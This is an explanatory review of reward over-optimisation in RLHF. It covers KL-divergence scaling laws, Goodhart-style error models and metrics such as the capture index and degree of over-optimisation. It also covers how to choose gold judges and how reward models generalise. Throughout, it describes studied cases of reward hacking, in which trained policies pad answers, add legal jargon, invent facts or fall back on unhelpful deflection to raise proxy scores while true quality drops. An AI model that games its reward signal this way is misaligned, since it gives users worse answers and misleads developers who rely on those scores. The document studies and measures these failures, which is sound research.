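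Raychev and colleagues also trained policies of several sizes on a 4-billion-parameter reward model. When the reward model reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended at around step 460. When the reward model gave only a verdict, larger policies did better. The large policy's early peak may not contradict the 2022 result, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence. A large policy could peak after fewer steps and still be just as far from its starting point.

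### KL divergence as a budget

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. For best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each PPO update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this increase is unrelated to reward. For example, if a policy starts using "large" more often than "big", its KL divergence rises but the quality of its answers stays the same.

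A PPO policy at a KL divergence of 20 nats has not necessarily been optimised more than a best-of-n policy at 8. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisers. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, though PPO had a larger gap between the two rewards early on and reached a higher gold peak. KL figures from different studies may not be comparable either. Coste and colleagues, for example, estimated KL divergence under PPO by averaging half the square of the log probability ratio, because the plain average of the log ratio is noisy and can be negative.

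Many developers add a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. In the 2022 experiments it worked only as a form of early stopping. At the same KL distance, penalised policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalised ones but about the same gold reward. For example, stopping an unpenalised run at 20 nats, instead of letting it continue to 100, would give about the same gold reward as a penalised run that settles at 20. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

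Early stopping is still useful if it comes at the right time, but choosing the KL penalty is hard without seeing the gold reward. Coste and colleagues needed a coefficient of 0.2 to remove over-optimisation with a single reward model when 25% of its training labels were wrong, and this significantly lowered the gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared several KL penalties with its own training method, and only its own method avoided over-optimisation at larger KL divergences. It also tested a constrained version of PPO that held the proxy reward near a chosen threshold. The gold reward kept changing, so reaching a target proxy score is not a reliable signal to stop.

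### Why random error does not explain the decline

The simplest explanation for over-optimisation is that reward models are noisy. An optimiser selects for high scores, and some scores are high by luck. This explains why the gold reward falls short of the proxy reward, but in its simplest form it cannot explain why the gold reward goes down.

Let G be the gold reward of a response and P = G + Z its proxy reward, where the error Z is independent of G. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean zero, G with variance σ² and Z with variance τ². We want the average of G among responses with a given proxy score. Write

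G = cP + W,

and choose c so that the remainder W is uncorrelated with P. The covariance of G and P is σ², because Z is independent of G, and the variance of P is σ² + τ². This gives c = σ²/(σ² + τ²). For variables that are jointly normal, uncorrelated means independent, so W averages zero whatever the value of P. Therefore

average of G given P = P × σ²/(σ² + τ²).

If the error has half the variance of the gold reward, the factor is two thirds. Responses with a proxy score of 3 then have an average gold reward of 2, and those with a proxy score of 6 have an average of 4. The gap between the two scores grows from 1 to 2, but the responses with the higher proxy score are still better on average. Under these assumptions, selecting for higher proxy scores always raises the average gold reward. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

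*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers the case where the error is still independent but has a heavy tail, so that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Very high scores are then almost always due to extreme errors, and responses with those scores are on average no better than any others. As selection for high scores gets stronger, the average gold reward returns to its starting value. A policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward this way with almost no KL divergence, because it only has to produce the extreme responses occasionally. If the tails are light, the gold reward can instead grow without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided that gold rewards have no upper limit.

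Heavy-tailed error doesn't seem to cause the loss of true quality in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored thousands of token sequences with two open reward models, and the scores looked roughly normal in most of the tests. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average proxy reward by only about 0.02. Independent error also doesn't easily explain why quality would fall below its starting level, because even when the error is heavy-tailed, quality only returns to that level.

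Kwa and colleagues also think the remaining assumption, independence, is violated in practice. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main cause is responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers may really have been better throughout the training pairs, but the policy moves on to lengths where this is no longer true. The error is then not random, because it grows in the direction training pushes the policy. The calculation above also assumes that the optimiser selects responses by score alone, as best-of-n does, whereas PPO may favour kinds of high-scoring response that are easier to learn. If padding is easier to learn than accuracy, quality will be worse than the calculation predicts.

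If Gao and colleagues are right about the cause, retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses should help. For k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k, they calculate a total gold reward of d(a − b log d + b log k), so retraining adds b × d × log k. With the constants in the earlier table, four rounds would raise the gold reward at d = 10 from 1.55 to 3.63. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

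### Quality need not rise first

True quality often rises before it falls, but this is not guaranteed. Wahi shows this using an exact model with five possible responses and two proxies. One proxy overrates responses that the starting policy rarely gives, and the other overrates its most common response.

| Response | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy with rare errors | Proxy with a common error |
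|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Best-of-n gives the following averages, which follow directly from the probabilities without any sampling.

| n | Rare errors: proxy reward | Rare errors: gold reward | Common error: proxy reward | Common error: gold reward |
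|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

With rare errors, the gold reward more than doubles before it collapses. With the common error, it falls from the start because the response that gains probability is worthless. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which PPO approximates, shows both patterns as the penalty weakens. With the rare errors, its gold reward peaks at about 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi tried.

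An ordinary accuracy test would also clearly separate the two proxies. On pairs of distinct responses from the starting policy, the proxy with rare errors is right 94% of the time, while the one with a common error is right only 21% of the time. A developer would probably reject the second proxy before running PPO. This may be one reason why published curves usually rise at first, since reward models that would make quality fall immediately are the easiest to catch with a fixed test.

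Quality can still decline early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO rather than PPO. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50%, 44% and 33%, while the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. With so few questions, each accuracy figure is uncertain by several points, but the decline over the whole run is much clearer. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

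The gold reward curve can take other shapes too. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four for best-of-n: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. The paper also states a theorem that the gold reward changes direction at most once as n grows, but this doesn't hold without further conditions on the gold reward. Suppose four responses have starting probabilities of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, proxy scores that increase in that order, and gold rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The average gold reward rises from 0.09 at n = 1 to 0.73 at n = 25, falls to 0.31 at n = 300 and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. A decline in gold reward therefore doesn't prove that further optimisation can only lower it.

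### How much gain the training data can support

The 2022 formulas describe how quality changes with KL divergence but have no clean rule for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

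The theory treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and assumes that the starting policy's probabilities don't depend on those rewards. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by Δ produces a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²) nats from the original, so a policy K nats from the starting policy can raise the mean gold reward by at most σ√(2K).

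The limit from data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The best a policy can do is to pick the best of those 2M, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. The full bound also includes the share p of responses that suit a given prompt:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

If every response suited every prompt, 10,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 4.5σ and 300,000 would allow 5.2σ, so thirty times as much data would raise the maximum gain by only 16%. The formula also suggests that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

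This bound is a ceiling and doesn't predict the whole curve. It stays flat once K passes log M, whereas real curves often fall. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues assume an ideal reward model, which gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. Optimising that model never lowers the expected gold reward, so under this theory over-optimisation must come from differences between a trained reward model and the ideal one.

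A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, applied best-of-n, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They fitted straight lines to these peaks against different functions of M. The results below are for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, with labels that always followed the gold reward.

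| Function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √log M from log M, because log M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6, and √log M is nearly linear in log M over that range. When a third of the labels were wrong, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage. The choice matters more for extrapolation. With 100 times as much data as the largest set, log M predicts a further gain of 74% of the increase seen so far, and √log M predicts 59%.

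Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. They tested best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty. Both methods are limited to responses the starting policy produced, and on these samples neither can exceed about 9 nats of KL divergence. PPO can move much further from the starting policy and uses KL divergence less efficiently, so the advice to allow 2.3 more nats for ten times the data cannot be applied directly to a PPO run. Reaching the peaks also requires using the gold reward to choose n, which a developer normally cannot do.

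## Which measurements would show that over-optimisation has been reduced?

To show that a new reward model reduces over-optimisation, a developer has to compare training runs, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used and where the runs stop. The proxy reward cannot distinguish good runs from bad ones, because it rises in both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Researchers then condense such results into summary measures. In the table, P and G are the proxy and gold rewards of the trained policy, P₀ and G₀ are those of the starting policy, and G* is the gold reward of a policy trained on the gold reward.

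| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy–gold gap | (P − P₀) − (G − G₀) | Low |
| Capture index | 1 − (G − G₀)/(P − P₀) | Low |
| Peak gold reward | Highest G at any checkpoint | High |
| KL at the peak | KL divergence at that checkpoint | High |
| Fall from the peak | Peak G − final G | Low |
| Normalised drop ratio | (G − G₀)/(G* − G₀) | High |
| Degree of over-optimisation | Area between the proxy and gold curves, divided by the area under the gold curve | Low |

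Most of these measures improve if the developer simply trains less.

### Two reward models on the PPO curve

In the PPO formula from Gao and colleagues, gold reward is d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose two invented reward models both have a = 1, but b is 0.4 for model A and 0.3 for model B. A's gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48 (about 20 nats of KL), while B's peaks at 3.09 when d = 10.3 (about 106 nats).

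The other measures need a proxy reward and a policy trained on the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, so suppose that both proxy rewards equal d. Suppose also that the policy trained on the gold reward would reach a gold reward of d at the same KL divergence.

| Reward model | KL (nats) | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap | Fall from the peak | Drop ratio | Degree of over-optimisation |
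|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| A | 20 | 1.79 | 2.68 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| A | 106 | 0.69 | 9.60 | 1.10 | 0.07 | 2.76 |
| B | 5 | 1.70 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| B | 20 | 2.46 | 2.01 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| B | 106 | 3.09 | 7.20 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.23 |

At equal KL divergence, B is at least as good as A on every measure. But if one team stops training with A at 5 nats and another stops training with B at 20, A has the smaller gap, the higher drop ratio and the lower degree of over-optimisation, and neither run has declined. B has still produced the better policy (2.46 against 1.52), and A is the reward model that would ruin its policy if training continued.

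### What each measure can and cannot show

The gap between proxy and gold rewards is meaningful only if both are in the same units. Gao and colleagues therefore rescaled the proxy to best fit the gold model's preference probabilities. Even in matching units, the gap can widen while quality improves. For example, B's gap grows from 0.54 to 7.20 as its gold reward almost doubles.

In real comparisons too, a fix can raise the gold score and still look like a failure when judged by the gap alone. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies with GRPO, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a checklist. Every 20 steps, that model and a stronger one, whose grades served as the gold reward, graded the same answers to separate test prompts. They propose leaving a random part of the checklist out of the reward at each training step. With a 1.7-billion-parameter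 policy on medical questions, dropping about 30% of the criteria raised the gold score late in training from 16.3% to 18.0%, but the gap between the two models' scores also rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.7 points.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) propose the capture index in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where they describe unearned proxy reward as economic rent. An index of 0 means gold reward rose as much as proxy reward, 1 means it did not rise, and above 1 means it fell. They calculate the index only once the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, because dividing by a smaller gain makes it unstable. Their policies, trained with RLOO and a KL penalty, ended with indices between 0.41 and 0.66. In one run the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, but gold reward levelled off around step 370 and did not measurably fall afterwards. Under the definition used here,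 that run shows little over-optimisation, although almost all of its later proxy gains came with no rise in gold reward.

Peak gold reward is the best quality a developer could get from the reward model by stopping training at the right moment. The KL divergence at the peak shows how far the policy can move before quality declines. This divergence is hard to measure precisely because the gold reward curve is flat near the top. A's gold reward is within 5% of its maximum anywhere between about 10 and 36 nats, so a small error in the gold reward can move the apparent peak a long way.

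A fix can reduce the fall in gold score after its peak without raising the peak much. When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% without their method and at 31.5% when they dropped about half the criteria. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the scores were 28.2% and 30.1%. Such a fix mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training.

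Noise exaggerates the fall from the peak to the final checkpoint, because the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. Suppose true quality stays flat over 60 checkpoints and each measurement has an independent error of 0.05 standard deviations. The highest measurement will be about 0.12 standard deviations above the true quality, so quality will typically appear to have fallen by about that much by the final checkpoint. For this reason, Wang and colleagues measured the fall on a smoothed curve, and found falls of 0.00 to 0.10 standard deviations in their main runs.

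A higher normalised drop ratio is better, despite the name. Wen and colleagues wanted to use it to estimate regret, for which lower is better. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one within the same KL budget, divided by the distance between the best and the worst. A drop ratio of 1 means that training on the proxy produced as good a policy as training on the gold reward. If training on the gold reward helped, a negative ratio means that training on the proxy made the policy worse. The ratio can exceed 1 if the run on the gold reward went badly. It also depends on the length of the run. In the example, B's policy improves between 20 and 106 nats, but its ratio drops from 0.55 to 0.30 because training on the gold reward would have improved the policy faster.

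Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, define the degree of over-optimisation as

γ = ∫ |gold(x) − proxy(x)| dx / ∫ gold(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence and both integrals run from zero to the largest value tested. They calculate it from curves fitted to best-of-n results instead of PPO runs, with up to 1,024 samples, or 5.9 nats. The gold reward is either another reward model's score or the share of correct answers to maths problems.

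γ has the advantage of using the whole curve rather than one checkpoint. However, it can be well above zero even when gold reward never falls, as in every row for B. Because γ uses an absolute value, a proxy that scores good responses too low can also have the same γ as one that scores bad responses too high. Most importantly, γ depends on the range. A's γ is 0.23 up to 5 nats and 2.76 up to 106 nats, so γ values are comparable only if they cover the same range.

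Another useful check is the proxy's accuracy on the policy's current responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses Dr. GRPO and a method of its own, records every 50 steps how often the proxy and a gold model rank pairs of these responses the same way. A fall in agreement can be a sign of the problem in the three-response example, where accuracy dropped to zero as the policy changed. But agreement can also fall harmlessly if training makes the policy's responses more alike. More pairs will then be close in quality, and the two models will rank more of them differently even if neither model has a serious fault.

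### Designing a fair comparison

The two-model example is a reason to compare policies at the same KL divergence rather than after the same number of steps. Checkpoints rarely fall at exactly the chosen KL divergence, so Wang and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring checkpoints, using the square root of the KL divergence as the scale. The comparison needs more than one KL value, because A and B differ by only 0.18 at 5 nats but by 2.40 at 106 nats.

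At least the baseline run needs to continue past its peak, because otherwise there is no decline for the new reward model to prevent. If the run with the new reward model never declines, the researcher can only report that its peak lies beyond the last KL divergence tested. Yang and colleagues extended their main comparison to two full passes over the training prompts to check whether their fix had only delayed the decline. The gap between the two runs persisted, but they ran each condition only once.

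Comparing policies only at the same KL divergence can favour a method that diverges in ways unrelated to reward, such as choosing different synonyms. At 20 nats, that method's policy has been optimised less for the proxy reward than the baseline, so it may show less hacking. Comparing the policies at the same proxy reward would reveal this. Yang and colleagues could make this comparison at step 600, where the proxy pass rates of their 8-billion-parameter runs were within 1.3 points of each other. Dropping half the criteria raised the gold pass rate by up to 3.6 points on medical questions and 7.3 on science questions.

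Comparing policies at matched KL divergence can give a different answer from comparing them at matched proxy reward. The KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but left the gold reward unchanged, so it shows no benefit at matched KL divergence. At matched proxy reward, the penalised policy has moved less from the initial policy, so it has the higher gold reward once past the gold-reward peak. Researchers should report both comparisons. Matching on proxy reward works best when both runs use the same reward model, since equal scores from different reward models need not represent equal optimisation, even after rescaling.

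The baseline also needs a well-chosen KL penalty, or the new method may outperform it only because the penalty was badly set. For two of its four policies, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selected the coefficient from six values between 0 and 0.2.

With several seeds per condition, the confidence interval can reflect variation between training runs as well as between prompts. Wang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which meant resampling prompts and seeds at random, recalculating the measure many times and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. With three seeds per condition, they tested whether a reward model from the same model family as the policy was easier to exploit. The estimated difference in the capture index at 4 nats was 0.002, but the interval ran from −0.100 to 0.101. An experiment of that size could easily miss a fix that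 lowered the index by 0.05.

With so many measures available, a researcher could also pick whichever one favours the new method. Wang and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before running each experiment and logged any later changes.

### Choosing the judge

All of these measures depend on the gold reward, and the greatest danger is that it makes the same mistakes as the proxy. Write

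proxy reward = quality + s + p,

gold reward = quality + s + g,

where s is the error that both share and p and g are their separate errors. The gap between them is p − g, so the shared error cancels out. Suppose that training lowers true quality by 0.2, and that both models overrate the longer answers by 0.5. The proxy overrates them by a further 0.4. The proxy reward rises by 0.7 and the gold reward by 0.3, which looks like modest progress with a gap of 0.4. The real gap is 0.9, and the policy has become worse.

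Gao and colleagues say that results with a synthetic gold model might not carry over to the real world, and they give correlation between reward models as one reason. Reward models can be correlated because they share preference data or a base model. Using the same checklist in training and evaluation has a similar effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this to isolate the training judge's mistakes, so its design can't detect a policy that satisfies a badly written checklist in full.

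A constant bias in the judge is less serious because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it moves the whole gold curve up or down but can't make the curve fall while the proxy rises. A bias that depends on the policy's behaviour can produce that pattern. For example, if the gold judge scores long answers too low, its scores will fall as the policy's answers get longer, even if they are as good as before. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at which criteria the proxy credited wrongly and how the answers had changed.

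Wang and colleagues used the average of two gold reward models, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model. The two agreed on 91.4% of pairs, but they belong to the same series, so their agreement doesn't rule out shared errors from similar training data. Two judges from a third family, Gemma, agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs, and a Claude model agreed with it on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. In a check for length bias, the gold reward scored the shorter response higher in 55.6% of pairs.

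*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses three judges from different families and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree, which guards well against undeserved credit. If each judge wrongly accepted 10% of failed criteria and wrongly rejected 10% of met ones, with independent errors, the panel would accept only 0.1% of the failed criteria but reject 27% of the met ones. Its scores are therefore likely to be too low, and are safer for comparing policies than for judging one on its own. Each judge's agreement with human graders is similar to the agreement between humans found in earlier work, which is encouraging. However, agreement on ordinary answers may not hold on heavily optimised ones, so some of the human checks should use responses from late in training.

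A judge also stops being independent once its scores enter training. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random 2% of responses and added a large penalty where the proxy had overrated the response. The capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.20, which suggests half as much hacking, but independently judged quality barely changed. The Gemma judges, which played no part in training, preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the penalties.

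### Checking for particular hacks

Gold reward is an average and doesn't show what the policy has learned to do. Checking the policy's behaviour directly shows this and can reveal hacks that the gold judge misses.

Response length is the easiest measurement to track. In one set of runs by Wang and colleagues, average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens. To estimate its effect, they compared responses of different lengths that runs with different seeds had produced for the same prompt at the same step. Length was associated with 14% to 30% of the growth in the proxy–gold gap, depending on the policy and reward model. Gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies and fell for the Llama ones, so longer answers aren't always padding. A length penalty cut responses to 152 tokens but also lowered the win rate against the starting policy from 66.6% to 60.4%.

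A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a judge would prefer the new policy if both answers were equally long. The usual method fits a model that predicts the judge's choice from the two policies and the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, the controlled win rate is 53%. The correction can also remove real quality, because some answers are long for good reasons. It does not correct for headings, flattery or false confidence.

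Editing the responses gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Wang and colleagues removed one feature at a time, such as formatting, disclaimers or lists of resources, and rescored the otherwise unchanged text. Formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in the gap when a Qwen policy trained on a Qwen reward model, but at most 4% under a Llama reward model. All eight edits together accounted for between 6% and 30% of the growth, so checking only for these features would have missed most of it.

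Some of the rest consisted of invented facts. Wang and colleagues asked each policy about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws and towns, and separately asked it ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Reward model used in training | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 41% | 10% | 83% |
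| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The policies trained with the Llama reward model did very well on invented details, but they had largely stopped answering questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A test for unsupported claims therefore needs to be paired with a test for unhelpful refusals. The results from before PPO training also matter, because both policies already invented details most of the time.

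*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures hacking directly, using a judge not used in training to label each response as a hack or not. It reports the share of hacks among all responses and among those that the proxy reward model scored above the starting policy's response to the same prompt. If 100 of 1,000 responses are hacks, and 90 of those are among the 400 responses that gained proxy reward, the rates are 10% and 22.5%. This suggests that the reward model tends to score hacks higher and that they aren't just carried over from the starting policy.

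People should check a sample of these labels without knowing which policy wrote each response. Half the sample could be random, to estimate how common each hack is, and half could come from responses where the proxy and gold rewards disagree most, to find new hacks. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of their judge's labels by hand and found one borderline error, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%.

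### A logged case from legal reasoning

In the legal study *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell early in a GRPO run while the proxy reward rose, which shows why it helps to combine these checks. The study used a single seed and no learned reward model. Its proxy was a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

Over the full run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2% because the policy had mostly stopped giving readable answers. The prompt asked for a final line stating yes or no, and the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Becoming worse at law would not by itself explain the drop, since random guessing would score about 50%. Among responses with a readable answer, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 55.6% before training, but the later figure comes from only about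 35 responses and is too uncertain to show an improvement.

Response length is a likely cause. In the length log, responses averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 over the second half of training, close to the 256-token limit. The proxy kept rewarding extra words beyond that limit, so many responses were probably cut off before the answer line. The policy may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing the same policy with a higher limit would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't do this.

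Two of its own diagnostics worked poorly. One scored how much a response looked like legal writing, using the same three features as the proxy. After training, almost every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other subtracted the gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward, after using the first tenth of training (about 48 steps) to put them on a common scale. This assumes that the two rewards move together at the start, but held-out accuracy had dropped by 17 points by step 45.

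## What does generalisation to unseen scenarios mean here?

Researchers use "generalisation" for at least four different claims about a reward model or the policy trained on it. One design is called the Generalizable Reward Model, but it isn't clear from the name which of these claims applies.

| Claim | Prompts | Responses | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source accuracy | New ones from the reward model's own data source | From the same source | Reward model |
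| New-prompt accuracy | From another source | From a fixed dataset | Reward model |
| On-policy accuracy | Those used in PPO | From the policy at that point in training | Reward model |
| Policy transfer | Absent from the policy's training | From the trained policy | Policy |

Suppose a travel company trains a reward model on comparisons of answers to rail travel questions, all taken from its phone app. The model ranks 85% of held-out app pairs correctly, so its same-source accuracy is good. The company also receives emails, which often contain several questions. App users preferred short replies, but email writers prefer replies that answer every question. The reward model still scores short replies higher, so its new-prompt accuracy is poor.

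Even if the reward model ranked the email pairs well, it could fail during PPO. Perhaps neither dataset contains an answer that promises free rebooking after a missed connection, because the starting policy almost never writes one. If the reward model happens to score such promises highly, PPO will make them common, and on-policy accuracy will fall. The reward model could also do better during PPO than on the app pairs. The answers in those pairs may be so close in quality that it ranks only 60% of the pairs correctly, while the answers PPO produces differ enough for the reward model to rank them correctly.

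Now suppose the reward model correctly scores everything the policy writes about trains. The policy may still do badly on questions about visas, for instance by answering at once when the answer depends on the traveller's nationality. But if it learned from the train questions to ask for missing details, that habit would help with visas, even if the reward model ranked visa answers no better than chance. The company doesn't use the reward model after training, so its errors on visas would do no harm.

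### Telling the claims apart

An experiment can separate these claims by varying the reward model's data, the PPO prompts and the test prompts independently. The travel company could train one reward model on comparisons about trains and another on comparisons about visas. It could then run PPO with each reward model on each kind of question, and test all four policies on both kinds. The gains in gold reward might look like this (the figures are invented).

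| Reward model's data | PPO prompts | Gain on train questions | Gain on visa questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | Trains | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Trains | Visas | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Visas | Trains | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Visas | Visas | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When PPO used visa questions, the reward model trained on visa data raised answer quality on those questions by 1.0, while the one trained on data about trains lowered it by 0.1. The second reward model therefore misjudges visa answers. But when PPO used only questions about trains, the same reward model produced a policy that improved by 0.6 on visa questions. Anyone who ran only that experiment might have concluded that the reward model could judge visa answers. Malik and colleagues also saw PPO results drop significantly when the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts came from different sources.

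A control policy trained on the gold reward shows how much transfer is possible. If training it on scenarios about trains also brings little improvement on scenarios about visas, a better reward model wouldn't have helped. Measuring on-policy accuracy also requires judges to compare pairs of responses sampled from each policy at several checkpoints. With three seeds, the design takes 12 PPO runs plus six for the controls.

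Tests of the reward model alone need a similar separation. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) distinguishes prompt shift, where the test prompts come from a different distribution, from response shift, where the prompts are similar but the responses come from a different source. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measures accuracy when the prompts, the responses or both change. Responses from another model are still a milder test than PPO, because that model was not trained to maximise the reward model's score. Razin and colleagues likewise treat accuracy on a policy's own responses as a separate quantity.

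Each pair among the reward model's data, the PPO prompts and the test prompts also needs an overlap check. Malik and colleagues compared their benchmark's prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and removed any overlap. About 70% of the benchmark consists of previously unreleased human prompts. Exact text matching misses reworded questions, so the check should also look for prompts with the same meaning. An experiment whose PPO prompts overlap with the reward model's data can't show that the reward model handles new prompts, though the overlap isn't necessarily a mistake.

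### Why a gain on the same source is weak evidence

High accuracy on held-out prompts from the same source shows that a model has not merely memorised its training examples. But those prompts share the source's quirks. If short answers won in the app's training pairs, they probably won in its held-out pairs too, so a reward model that simply favours short answers will do well on both.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows that reward models can have similar same-source accuracy and still prefer different responses. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. On summarisation, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two of these models with different pretraining seeds chose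 a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

Some of those choices were probably near-ties, but reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the winning responses significantly lower than models with the same seed, so the disagreement is not just noise between equally good answers. PPO reduced agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. A developer could not have used held-out accuracy to choose among the 25.

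Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that separates new prompts from new responses. For rewards between 0 and 1,

|average proxy reward − average gold reward| ≤ C(prompt) × C(policy) × E,

where E is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution. C(prompt) measures how far the new prompts differ from those in the reward model's data. To compute it, we divide each prompt's new probability by its old one, square the result, average over the old distribution and take the square root. Suppose 90% of the reward model's data is about trains and 10% about visas, but the policy faces equal numbers of each. Treating each topic as a single prompt gives

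C(prompt) = √(0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1) = 1.67.

If the reward model's data contains no visa questions, C(prompt) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, however accurate the reward model is on questions about trains. Similarly, the guarantee in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) for its training method extends to new prompts only if the training prompts cover them well.

Tang and colleagues also show that sampling more responses per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts. By the same reasoning, a thousand prompts from one app give a precise estimate for that app but still sample only one source.

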